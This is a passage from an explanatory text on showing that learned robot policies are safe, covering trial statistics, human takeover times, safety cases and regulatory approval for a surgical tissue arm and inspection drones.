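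*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model that separates the overall probability of failure from the probability of failing again right after a failure. If the probability of failing again is 90%, failures come in runs of ten on average. For the same overall probability of failure, these runs are rarer than single failures would be, so a test can more easily miss them. Showing that the overall probability is below one in a thousand then takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, instead of the 2,995 needed if trials were independent.

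The mix of patients or weather can bias the result even when the trials are independent. Suppose the tissue policy fails once in 10,000 operations on healthy fat and once in 100 on inflamed fat. If 1% of the test patients have inflamed fat, the policy fails about once in 5,000 operations. In a hospital where 20% of patients have inflamed fat, it fails about once in 480. The company should therefore calculate a separate limit for each important group. If 30 of its 3,000 failure-free trials involved inflamed fat, the upper limit on that group's failure rate is 9.5%.

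A software change raises a different problem, because the trial count applies only to the version that the company tested. When the FAA set durability and reliability tests for Wing's delivery drone, an industry group asked it not to restart the count after a failure if the applicant had found and fixed the cause. The FAA answered in the Federal Register's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2024) that it would decide case by case, depending on how much of the design had to change, and might reset the hours to zero.

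Some statistical methods carry over evidence from before a system changed. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), one of them assumes that the change improved the system. That assumption is plausible when a programmer corrects one line of code, but harder to defend for a retrained policy, which may fail where the old one succeeded.

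Companies can also fool themselves by retesting. A policy that fails on average once in a thousand trials has a 5% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. If a company puts 14 versions with this failure rate through the same test, there is about a 51% chance that at least one will pass. An assessor should therefore ask for the results of every version, including those the company abandoned.

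### Importance sampling

Most simulated encounters are easy and reveal little. With importance sampling, engineers make dangerous conditions common in the simulator and then correct for having done so. Each failure under condition x gets the weight

p(x) ÷ q(x)

where p(x) is how likely the condition is in real use and q(x) is how likely it was in the simulation. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs.

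Suppose a drone fails whenever a gust is more than four standard deviations above average. If gusts follow a normal distribution, this happens in about 32 encounters per million. Engineers would need about 3.2 million ordinary runs to estimate that rate with a standard error of 10% of its value. If they centre the simulated gusts on that threshold instead, half the runs fail, each failure gets a weight of at most 0.00034 to correct for the stronger gusts, and about 450 runs give the same precision.

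This saving depends on knowing p(x). If the standard deviation of real gusts is 10% larger than the engineers assumed, the true failure rate is more than four times their estimate, and further simulation won't reveal the error. Engineers also have to know roughly which conditions cause failures. Adaptive stress testing can help identify them, but if the real danger is a late radio message in calm air, a simulator that generates mostly gusty conditions will hardly ever produce it. The result also doesn't account for the simulation gap.

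### Prior evidence

Before the first flight, an assessor may already have proofs, simulation results and the record of earlier versions. In a Bayesian argument, the assessor expresses this knowledge as a probability distribution over the failure rate and updates it after the trials. Few people can justify a complete distribution, so in conservative Bayesian inference the assessor states only the properties they can defend, and the method uses the least favourable distribution with those properties.

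For example, an assessor may have confidence θ that the policy fails at most once in 10,000 trials, and no opinion beyond that. In the least favourable case, the policy either fails exactly that often or fails slightly more than once in a thousand. After n clean trials, the probability that it meets a limit of one in a thousand is at least

θ × 0.9999^n ÷ [θ × 0.9999^n + (1 − θ) × 0.999^n]

An assessor whose initial confidence θ is 90% needs 830 clean trials to reach 95% confidence. Starting at 80% takes 1,731 trials, and starting at 50% takes 3,270, which is more than the classical method requires. The saving therefore comes almost entirely from the assessor's initial confidence, which is hard to justify for reinforcement-learned control because it has almost no service record.

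Prior evidence better justifies starting with a small fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* describes a method by Bishop and colleagues in which a company expands its fleet in stages. At each stage, the evidence to date has to support a prediction of failure-free operation for a limited period ahead. The inspection company could add drones as it accumulates failure-free hours.

### Near misses

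Close calls are more common than collisions, so testers can learn from them sooner. Suppose that in 3,000 encounters the drones come within 10 metres of each other 300 times, within 8 metres 30 times and within 6 metres three times. The count falls tenfold for every 2 metres closer. If the pattern continues, the drones will break the 2-metre limit about once in 100,000 encounters, a rate too low to measure directly in 3,000 encounters.

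The calculation assumes that the worst encounters are more extreme versions of the ordinary ones. A policy that turns slightly late will produce many close passes before a collision, but a drone that receives no signal from the other drone may fly straight into it without any earlier close pass. So near misses are good evidence about timing and braking but poor evidence about lost signals and software faults. For the tissue arm, the peak pull in each operation could be used in the same way as near misses, but it would be poor evidence about failures caused by a stuck force sensor.

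### An independent monitor and shared causes

Adding an independent monitor seems to reduce the number of trials the most. If the policy fails once in a thousand encounters and the monitor misses one failure in a thousand, both fail once in a million encounters. The company could support each figure with 2,995 failure-free trials, about 6,000 in total, instead of testing the combination three million times.

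That figure assumes independent failures. Suppose 5% of each component's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a wrong position signal:

- **Shared causes:** 0.05 × 0.001 = 50 in a million
- **Separate causes that coincide:** 0.00095 × 0.00095 = 0.9 in a million

The total is about 51 in a million, or 51 times the figure for independent components. Improving the monitor's own software would hardly change the total, because nearly all the risk comes from the shared cause.

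The inspection drones' budget of five collisions per million encounters rests on the same assumption. If 5% of the policy's failures also disable the braking device, the collision rate rises to about 30 per million encounters. At two encounters per hour, that is one collision every 17,000 flight hours instead of every 100,000.

Testing can't easily settle how much the two components share, because showing directly that they fail together less than once in a million encounters would take the three million trials the company wanted to avoid. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, make this objection to separately written versions of a program. They argue that when the required reliability is very high, experiments can't justify assuming that the versions fail independently, and subjective arguments are too weak to justify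 it either.

A learned policy and a simple distance check probably have less in common than two programs written to the same specification, but the company should still give the monitor its own sensor, power supply and clock. The company can then deliberately corrupt each input the two components still share and count how often both fail. This test won't produce a reliable figure for the whole system, but it can reveal a 5% overlap in failures much sooner than ordinary flying.

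### What regulators accept

Clinical studies are far too small to establish the rates in the table. For drugs that patients take long term, the international guideline ICH E1 generally expects about 1,500 people to have received the drug before approval, including 100 for a year. It notes that if none of those 100 has a particular serious reaction, the true one-year rate is probably no more than 3%, by the 3/n rule. Surgical device studies often have fewer patients. If a study of the tissue arm in 300 patients found no arterial injuries, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

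Comparing the arm with surgeons takes even more patients. If surgeons cause an injury in one operation in a thousand and the arm halves that rate, a conventional trial would need about 47,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A regulator that approves such an arm after a few hundred operations therefore relies mostly on force limits, bench tests and the surgeon's ability to step in.

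The FAA's durability and reliability tests, a route to a type certificate for drones the FAA considers low-risk, come closer to a statistical argument. According to ASSURE's *Establish Risk-Based Thresholds for Approvals Needed to Certify UAS for Safe Operation* (2022), a study for the FAA, such a drone must stay below 400 feet, keep away from open-air crowds and known icing, and have no more than 25,000 foot-pounds (about 34,000 joules) of kinetic energy. Each inspection drone has 1,350 joules at cruising speed.

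The FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2022) for Amazon's MK27-2 delivery drone, for example, require the applicant to test a representative mix of routes and the worst combinations of weight, wind and temperature, with as many drones per pilot as it wants approved. Once a drone starts the tests, all its flights go into the report. The FAA allows no failures, which include any collision, loss of control or emergency landing outside the planned recovery area. A drone can therefore fail because its backup landed it safely in a field, which may tempt a company to make the backup less cautious.

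This route could suit a learned policy unusually well. EASA suggested that the FAA require a structured development process for critical software, but the FAA declined because it wanted to test the drone as a whole, so an applicant doesn't necessarily have to trace requirements to code. But the flight tests have to support most of the safety claim, which makes the number of hours flown matter a lot.

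The published criteria don't give a required number of flight hours. The FAA agrees on one with each applicant and requires fewer hours for farm work than for city deliveries. Matternet, whose M2 was the first delivery drone to get a type certificate, mentions tests over "thousands of flights". Even 5,000 flights without a failure would not rule out a failure rate of one in 1,670. A company would need about 30,000 hours without a loss of control to support SORA's figure for SAIL IV, which is one loss of control per 10,000 hours. Three drones each flying eight hours a day would take more than three years to log that many hours.

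For many new crewed aircraft, the FAA requires only 150 hours of function and reliability flights, or 300 with a new type of turbine engine (rule reproduced in training material from ARSA, a trade association for repair stations, 2025). On their own, 150 hours without a failure cannot rule out a rate of one failure every 50 hours. So few hours are acceptable because the manufacturer must also analyse the design and develop its software to the required assurance level. A drone maker that relies on flight tests has much less evidence from design analysis and software assurance.

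Some tests for extreme conditions require very few trials. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Development of a Durability and Reliability Flight Demonstration Program* (2020) requires at least three drones, all in a fixed configuration, and often only three flights at a limit such as the highest temperature. Three flights without a failure can't rule out a failure rate as high as 63% in that condition. They may be enough to find an overheating motor, which would probably fail every time, but a policy that misjudges one hot-weather encounter in 20 would pass all three flights 86% of the time.

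The required number of hours can also change during a project. Over the 23 months that ASSURE followed several applicants, the FAA stopped basing the requirement on population density and began using a "reliability category". Applicants then struggled to plan their tests and budgets. Before the first test flight, a company with a learned policy should agree with the FAA on how many hours it needs, which conditions those hours must cover and which software changes would restart the count.

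## Human supervision as a safety measure

The safety argument for the tissue arm depends partly on the surgeon stepping in when the policy goes wrong, and the drone company would like to rely on its pilot in the same way. But a person is a safeguard only if they can intervene effectively before the harm happens. Engineers can measure how long an intervention takes, much as they time a brake.

### From noticing to acting

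The supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and act. Then the machine has to respond. The condition is

notice + understand + decide + act + machine response < time to harm

Researchers usually measure the supervisor's response as takeover time, often measured from an alarm to the person's first movement of the controls. Measured this way, takeover time excludes the time needed to notice a problem that sets off no alarm and the time needed to finish the manoeuvre.

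Most data on takeover times come from drivers of partly automated cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, found mean takeover times between 0.69 and 19.79 seconds across studies, with an average of 2.72. Urgency generally made drivers faster, and demanding side tasks slowed them down. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites research in which individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds when nothing was urgent. The researchers recommended reporting the whole distribution because a few people respond very slowly.

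The closest evidence to a surgical measurement also comes from a driving experiment. *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* (Levendovics, Drexler et al., 2025) used the console of a da Vinci robot as a driving simulator. Fifteen licensed drivers typed a text message with their heads outside the console while the car drove itself. After 40 to 60 seconds, an alarm sounded, three seconds before the car reached a pedestrian. Mean takeover time was 2.82 seconds in runs with a collision and 2.7 seconds in runs without, so the average driver began to respond with about a fifth of a second left. Most collisions were with the kerb.

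A surgeon using the tissue arm would already be looking into the console, which should make taking over faster, but would have both hands busy with the other two arms. There seem to be no comparable published measurements of surgeons taking over from an autonomous robot.

### A surgeon with five seconds

Suppose an alarm sounds when the pull on the fold passes 2 newtons, and the company's limit is 4. Soft fat needs 0.4 newtons per millimetre of stretch, so the gripper can move another 5 millimetres before it reaches the limit. The arm takes 0.1 seconds to stop. Suppose also that surgeons take over in 2.8 seconds on average, like the drivers, and that half of them need more than 2.5 seconds. With a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, the results are:

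| Speed of the wrong pull | Time from alarm to limit | Takeovers that come too late |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mm/s | 0.25 s | Practically all |
| 2 mm/s | 2.5 s | 53% |
| 1 mm/s | 5 s | 9% |
| 0.5 mm/s | 10 s | 0.3% |

The shape of the distribution is an assumption, but any realistic shape gives the same pattern. At the arm's full speed, the surgeon offers no protection. Capping the speed at 0.5 millimetres per second wouldn't work, because the arm has to keep up with tissue that breathing moves at up to 5 millimetres per second. The arm therefore needs an automatic force limit to handle fast errors, since the surgeon can protect only against slow ones.

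The alarm setting matters as much as the speed. Pulls in the company's simulations reached 3.2 newtons, so an alarm set at 2 newtons would often sound during normal work. Raising it to 3 newtons halves the time the surgeon has to react, and at 1 millimetre per second the surgeon would then react too late 53% of the time instead of 9%.

Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy*, describe a robot that gives its supervisor a similar amount of time to respond. It removed tumours from eight artificial kidneys without cutting into any of the tumours. The robot aims to leave a 6-millimetre margin of tissue around the tumour and cuts at no more than 2 millimetres per second, which they calculate gives the supervisor about three seconds to respond. They didn't measure how long supervisors actually take. If response times followed the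 distribution assumed for the tissue arm, more than a third would be longer than three seconds. Halting the arms also doesn't switch off the cutting current, because the software can't control the generator, so an assistant has to unplug the tool's cable.

The supervisor might not see the error anyway. Kilmer and colleagues point out that a cut into a tumour often goes undetected until pathology results arrive hours or days later. To prevent unintended cutting, they therefore rely mainly on the supervisor approving each cutting plan before the arm moves.

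Plan approval removes the time pressure, but the surgeon still has to spot the mistake. In *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery*, Cho, Zou and colleagues (2026) describe their earlier experiments in which people checked how well a robot's three-dimensional model of the spine lined up with flat X-ray images. Participants could tell larger errors from smaller ones better than chance, but not well enough for reliable checking. Plan approval also doesn't suit the tissue arm, which may adjust its pull many times a second.

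### What supervising does to attention

Besides lack of time, Agler lists automation bias, loss of situational awareness and rejection of the automation as risks. These can make a supervisor less effective even when there is plenty of time.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced group graded 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced group fell from 80% to 20%. These radiologists were doing familiar work with no immediate risk of injuring a patient, unlike someone supervising a surgical robot.

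People also stop looking for problems that the machine doesn't report. In a simulated flying task run by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students with an automated aid missed 41% of the events that the aid failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without the aid. A surgeon who relies on the force alarm may likewise stop checking whether the tissue is turning pale.

Situational awareness means knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Levendovics and colleagues scored it by asking the drivers about the road, the traffic and the cause of the alarm. Scores averaged 3.9 in runs without a collision and 2.8 in runs with one, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.078). In the last two of the four scenarios, higher scores were associated with fewer collisions, but takeover time was not. A company that measures only how quickly surgeons take control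 could miss whether they understand the situation, which may matter more to the outcome.

Surgical automation can make an operation safer while lowering the operator's awareness. Fourteen medical students and new doctors drilled into the bone behind the ear of an artificial skull, once with a navigation system that stopped the drill at the edge of a safe zone and once without. The system reduced injuries, but the operators worked more slowly, had less attention to spare and were less aware of the situation. The benefit outweighs these drawbacks as long as the automatic stop works, but the operator is less able to act as a backup if it fails.

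Supervisors can also make the opposite mistake and reject the system. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people choose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human forecaster. Similarly, a surgeon who has seen a robotic arm slip once may stop using it permanently, and the hospital then loses whatever safety benefit it had.

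Supervisors' experience affects when they intervene. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices supervising a mobile robot intervened early, while experts waited until it met an obstacle and then steered it away more efficiently. Waiting is acceptable when a robot can stop safely at an obstacle, but an expert surgeon who waited in the same way while supervising a surgical robot could intervene too late.

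### Testing the person and the machine together

IEC 62366-1 is the usability standard for medical devices. The manufacturer describes the intended users and setting, identifies the mistakes those users could make, and selects the scenarios in which a mistake could cause harm. After improving the design through early trials, it runs a summative evaluation, a final test of those scenarios with representative users. For the tissue arm, these users would include surgeons who rarely use robots, surgeons who are enthusiastic about them, and bedside assistants.

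FDA guidance on human factors suggests testing at least 15 people from each user group. That is enough to find confusing buttons, but even if all 15 surgeons stop the arm in time, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 18%. To support the 0.3% in the table, the company would need about 1,000 takeovers without a failure. A small usability test therefore can't justify treating the surgeon as a highly reliable component.

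The test failures also have to be realistic. The drivers at the da Vinci console knew that an alarm was coming, whereas a surgeon might use the arm in 200 operations before it does anything wrong. Testers should introduce a fault without warning during a long, otherwise uneventful session. Some faults should not set off an alarm, because the sensor that triggers it may be the part that failed.

Alarms need to be tested separately because their timing and content affect how quickly people respond. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024), which concerns drone controllers, reviews driving experiments that show this. A warning sound 20 seconds before the request to take over made drivers brake sooner, while an explanation given at the same moment as the request delayed them. For the inspection drones, the system could use the flight plan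 to give the explanation a minute before the two are due to meet, then use only a short, distinctive sound in an emergency.

A robot can also request help when its uncertainty estimate is high. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) contrasts this with leaving the supervisor to decide when to intervene, which requires watching constantly and predicting the robot's next move. Automatic requests suit a surgeon who is busy dissecting, but testers must include cases where the policy is wrong and its uncertainty estimate is low.

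Handover between a robot and a person is itself a hazard. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) traced several unsafe actions to transitions in which the robot acted as if a person was still or ready when the person was tired or unsure. Its remedies include blocking movement until the user has given every required confirmation. Similarly, a surgical robot arm holding a fold of tissue could keep holding it until the surgeon's hand controller matches the gripper's position.

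Pressing a stop button doesn't complete the handover to a human operator. On *ARTS* (2026), a research platform for surgical autonomy, the supervisor's button stops all three arms and holds them still until someone performs a separate reset. If one arm were holding a fold of tissue while the surgeon operated the other two, this design would freeze the surgeon's instruments as well and leave the tissue under tension. Testers should therefore time the whole recovery, from the button press until the surgeon regains control.

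Training shortens long team procedures. In *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery*, three rounds of simulation cut the time to start chest compressions from 58.2 to 31.8 seconds. *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery*, a systematic review, describes a team that cut the time to switch to open surgery by 55.2% over 20 simulations. Practice didn't make the drivers at the da Vinci console take over faster, but they had fewer collisions in later runs. The company can therefore expect training to improve what surgeons do after taking over more than how quickly they take over.

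For aviation, EASA's concept paper on Level 1 and 2 systems sets objectives for explanations, human–AI teaming, the interface, and handling errors and failures. One teaming objective is to help the person and the system keep a shared picture of the situation. The inspection drones' screen could show which way each drone is about to turn, so the pilot can recognise a wrong turn before it happens. As with the surgeons, the company would have to test this display with ordinary pilots and deliberately introduced faults.

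### One person supervising many drones

A common formula for how many robots one person can manage, called fan-out, is

number of robots = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended, and interaction time is how long a person spends helping it each time it needs help. One formula for the number of robots a person can supervise divides neglect time by interaction time and adds one. If each inspection drone works unattended for four hours and then needs three minutes of help, the formula gives 240 ÷ 3 + 1 = 81 drones.

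That number holds only if the drones need help one at a time. With 20 drones, the supervisor is busy for 15 minutes of every hour, so about one request in four arrives while the supervisor is helping another drone. With 100 drones, each hour brings 75 minutes of work, which is too much for one person. If a line of gusts causes 20 drones to need help at once, the last one waits 57 minutes, longer than many small drones can stay in the air.

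Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell added the time drones spend waiting for the operator to a model of one person supervising several independent drones. The number of drones the operator was predicted to handle fell by up to 67%, mostly because operators didn't realise that a drone needed them. It still fell by 36% when the drones acted on their own unless the operator objected.

Automation helps with the workload. Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Dervon Chang had 36 licensed pilots fly one and then two simulated drones while searching for targets and monitoring the aircraft's systems. Spoken alerts and an autopilot each improved the pilots' overall performance. But the study tested at most two drones per pilot, so a company that wants one person to supervise 20 should test that person with 20, including several simultaneous failures.

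### The dispute over manual control

Under the FAA's proposed Part 108, flight coordinators would give high-level commands, such as "hold" or "land", through an automated system instead of steering the drone. DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025) summarises objections from more than 3,000 public comments. Industry groups and operators said the proposal effectively rules out direct control by a pilot. They argued that it removes human intervention as a safety backstop and would ground existing operations that depend on skilled pilots.

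Manual control would do almost nothing to prevent a collision in a close encounter. The inspection drones must react when their centres are 26.9 metres apart, and two drones flying toward each other at 8 metres per second each close that distance in 1.7 seconds. A pilot with the drivers' average takeover time would touch the controls about a second after the collision. One pilot also cannot steer 20 drones at once.

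The objection is much stronger for slow failures. Suppose a drone's satellite navigation fails above a street while its camera and motors still work. A skilled pilot could steer it to an empty car park, whereas an automatic "land" command might put it down in traffic. A high-level command also passes through the automation that may have failed, so it isn't an independent backup. The FAA could address both concerns by allowing direct control if an operator shows in tests over the real radio link that a pilot can use it in time.

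### Last defence or someone to blame

Many surgical researchers see supervision as indispensable for now. Fan, Eagleson and colleagues (2026) call it "a necessary intermediate step" in *Supervised Autonomous Bimanual Suction and Cauterization for Bleeding Control*, which presents a two-armed robot that clears blood and seals wounds in the spleen. Surgeons can handle events that no developer anticipated, and a surgeon finished the rabbit operation after the robot's joint limits stopped the arm. Patients also want surgeons there. Everyone interviewed for *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* expected the surgeon to be physically present, even if the robot did the work.

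Critics reply that a person can be present and responsible without real control. Cho and colleagues note that surgeons keep full legal and ethical responsibility, while researchers have given comparatively little thought to how surgeons can oversee these systems. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest person absorbs the blame for a failure as the front of a car absorbs a crash. If a robotic arm can exceed its force limit in a quarter of a second, a manufacturer that writes "the surgeon must monitor the arm at all times" in its manual has moved responsibility without reducing the risk.

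Critics are right that a supervisor cannot prevent errors that happen too fast to react to or that nobody can see, so a company should not credit the supervisor with preventing them. A surgeon should still be in the room to treat any bleeding that results. Before investigators decide who was at fault, they need to work out whether anyone could have stepped in, so the company should also record when each alarm sounded, what was on the screen and when the person responded.

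## The safety case and changes after approval

By the time the company applies for approval of the tissue arm, it has force measurements, proofs, failure searches and records of surgeons taking over. None of these shows on its own that the arm is acceptably safe. In the safety case, the company explains how the evidence as a whole supports that conclusion. It has to revisit the safety case whenever it changes the policy.

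### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is a record, such as a test result or a proof, that establishes facts. An argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim.

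The argument is the easiest part of a safety case to leave out. The company's earlier claim that breathing never raises the pull above 4 newtons failed because its argument was missing. The highest simulated pull was 3.2 newtons, which supports the claim only if the simulator is never wrong by more than 0.8 newtons, and the company had not stated that.

No single test can support a claim as broad as "the arm is acceptably safe", so engineers break it into narrower claims they can test. In a conventional project, the finished safety case stays largely valid until the next design change. Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out that the owner of an AI system may not control updates to a model that a supplier maintains. If the arm locates the artery with a supplier's vision network, an update to that network could invalidate the safety case even if the owner changes nothing.

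### AMLAS-RL stage by stage

AMLAS is a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a machine-learned component. Imrie and colleagues adapted it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL. At the end of each of its six stages, engineers fill in a ready-made argument pattern with the evidence they have collected.

| Stage | Takes in | Produces | Must justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the learned component | Safety requirements for the component | These requirements cover the component's share of the system's safety |
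| 2. Safety requirements | The component's requirements | Requirements that engineers can train and test against | The translation keeps the original meaning |
| 3. Data management | The translated requirements | Data requirements; plans for training, internal testing and verification | The policy will meet the right situations, in realistic form |
| 4. Learning | Requirements, training plan and internal test plan | The policy, a development log and internal test results | The chosen policy meets the requirements in the developers' own tests |
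| 5. Verification | Requirements, verification plan and policy | Verification results and log | The policy also passes tests that its developers didn't design |
| 6. Deployment | The policy, system requirements and descriptions, and realistic scenarios | Integration test results and a log of erroneous behaviour | The whole system is safe with the policy in it |

Stage 1 assumes the system's safety requirements are correct, so the wider safety case has to support them. Stage 2 was trivial for the delivery vehicle because the policy controls the whole vehicle. Stage 2 would take more work for the tissue arm, where a filter and a clutch together limit the pull.

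Stage 3 differs most from supervised learning. The AMLAS criteria for data are relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness, and Imrie and colleagues apply them to the simulator that generates the data. For the tissue arm, simulated fat would have to stretch like real fat (accuracy) and cover the full range of stiffness (completeness). The simulated force sensor would need the same delay as the real one (relevance), and rare situations would have to recur often enough in training (balance). Balance depends partly on the reward, which engineers don't design until stage 4. Imrie and colleagues leave this overlap between the stages for future work.

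A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers don't see it. For the vehicle, this team ran 500 random trials and 250 that started close to the obstacle. It also ran 5,000 trials to build a simplified model of the vehicle's status, its remaining energy, its distance to the obstacle, and its distance to the unsafe zones. A program called PRISM then calculated the overall probabilities from the chance of moving between the model's states.

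| Requirement | Random trials | Trials near the obstacle | Simplified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal in at least 60% of missions | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| At most 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.51 on average | 23.48 on average | 17.52 on average |
| Collide in at most 10% of missions | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues advise returning to stage 3 because of the failures near the obstacle. They describe stage 6 but didn't carry it out.

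The trials were too few for such narrow margins. The developers measured a 60.2% success rate in 1,000 trials, but a policy that reaches the goal 58% of the time would score at least that well in about 8% of such tests. The 57.6% result near the obstacle could also be due to chance, since a policy with a true rate of 60.8% would score that low or lower about one time in six. The model check adds little independent support because it uses the same policy and simulator.

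The paper also mixes up two labels. It defines state 2 as a collision and state 3 as reaching the goal, but its formulas require a probability of at least 0.6 for state 2 and at most 0.1 for state 3. As written, this means the vehicle must usually crash. The published results make sense only if the labels are swapped, so this is probably a printing mistake. But a checking program can prove a wrong formula as easily as a correct one, so someone has to compare each formula with the requirement in words.

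All the evidence comes from a simulator that Imrie and colleagues treat as a perfect copy of the vehicle and its surroundings. They plan to repeat the exercise with a physical robot. They don't write out the finished safety argument for the vehicle, so the case study tests the method's steps better than it tests the safety case those steps should produce.

### A short safety case for the tissue arm

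The company's top claim might be that the arm is acceptably safe when it holds a fold of fat at least 10 millimetres from the artery, in adults having their first abdominal operation, with a surgeon at the console. "Acceptably safe" here means, among other things, at most one arterial injury in 50,000 operations. Suppose the company has excluded the stiffest tissue, which lowers the highest plausible pull from 4.1 newtons to 3.7.

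| Claim | Main evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A. The hazard list and limits are right for this use | Hazard analysis, accident records, review by surgeons | The team may have missed a hazard |
| B. The policy keeps the pull below 4 newtons | Simulations checked against bench tests, failure searches | Living tissue may be stiffer than the specimens |
| C. If the policy fails, the force limit or the clutch stops the pull in time | Proofs about the force limit, bench tests with planted faults | One cause may disable both |
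| D. The policy refuses to start outside its operating domain | Trials with scarred tissue and with an artery too close | The camera may misjudge the distance |
| E. The surgeon can correct slow errors | Takeover trials with unannounced faults | Surgeons may be less alert after 200 uneventful operations |
| F. A pull below 4 newtons rarely injures living tissue | Animal studies with later tissue examination, first patients | **Weakest link:** nobody has established a safe limit |

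The argument is that the top claim follows if A to F are all true. Proofs can help support C but not F, and millions more simulated runs would strengthen only B. If F is false, the arm can work as designed and still injure patients.

Small doubts about individual claims add up. An assessor who has 5% doubt about each of the six claims can be sure only of being at least 70% confident that all six are true. If the doubt about claim F is 40% instead, that minimum falls to 35%. The company should therefore fund animal studies of tissue injury next, rather than more simulation.

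### The charge of confirmation bias

The best-known criticism of safety cases comes from Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA. She argues that people whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. The vehicle's developers showed this bias when they accepted an average as proof that the vehicle met a limit that applies to every mission.

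The standard example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft. In 2006, a Nimrod with a recent safety case caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared the case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for 30 years. A developer can easily make the same assumption about a policy that has completed a million simulated operations.

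Defenders of safety cases recommend independent review, and the vehicle study offers some support for it. A separate team found problems by deliberately testing starts near the obstacle, which the developers' 1,000 random trials hadn't singled out. Lee, Zhu and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited third parties check whether a case is complete and its evidence genuine. But the Nimrod safety case also had an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave found that the adviser had failed to do its job properly. Reviewers need time, access to the policy and the power to delay approval.

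The other remedy is to write the counter-arguments into the case. In Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, developers record "defeaters", reasons why a claim or argument might be wrong. They must refute each one or openly accept the remaining doubt. For claim F, one defeater would be that inflamed fat may tear at 3 newtons. The company can't refute it yet, so it should stay in the case as an open problem.

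Developers may still choose objections they know how to answer, so it would be better to leave choosing them to people who get credit for finding faults. The company could also plant a few errors, such as swapped labels, in a copy of the safety case and see how many its reviewers catch. If they miss most of them, their review gives little reason for confidence.

### Why retraining can break what worked

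The same weights in a policy affect many situations, so changing them to fix one fault can alter behaviour elsewhere.

Suppose a very simple policy calculates a drone's braking as

braking = w₁c + w₂g

where c is the closing speed and g is the crosswind, each scaled so that 1 is the highest value in the operating domain. Tests show that when both are 1, the drone brakes too weakly by 1 metre per second squared. The smallest change to the weights that corrects this adds 0.5 to each. The drone then brakes harder in a strong crosswind even when it is flying alone, with c at zero and nothing to avoid.

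A real network has many more weights, so the side effects are harder to predict. With reinforcement learning, the new policy has also learned from different experiences than the old one, even if the engineers changed only one penalty.

A retrained policy can fail less often overall and still fail in scenarios the old policy handled. Suppose the old policy fails 20 of 2,000 recorded scenarios and the new one fails 12. If the old policy handled seven of those 12, retraining has introduced seven new failures. The company should run both versions on the same scenarios and explain every new failure before release. Sometimes it can avoid retraining by tightening the filter or narrowing the operating domain.

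### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

A US manufacturer normally must file a new submission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve certain changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, describes what a plan for these changes should contain. The right-hand column shows what the company might write for the tissue arm.

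| Part of the plan | Purpose | Tissue arm |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | States which changes the company may make | Retrain on more examples of fat within the approved stiffness range; keep the same sensors and force limits |
| Modification protocol | Sets the methods for data, retraining, testing and release, with pass marks fixed in advance | Test on specimens kept out of training; compare old and new policies; release to three hospitals first |
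| Impact assessment | Weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how to reduce the risks | Better grip on stiff fat might mean rougher handling of soft fat, so test each separately |

The company can then release a retrained policy without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. It couldn't use this plan to add bowel tissue or raise the force limit. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and may require labelling, performance standards, and notification if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan.

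The test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from different sites. A company that updates its policy every few months also needs fresh test specimens, because otherwise it gradually selects policies that suit the old specimens.

The law requires a competitor that uses the arm as a predicate to compare its product with the version the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. This prevents an arm altered by a series of pre-approved updates from becoming the baseline for other devices without a full review.

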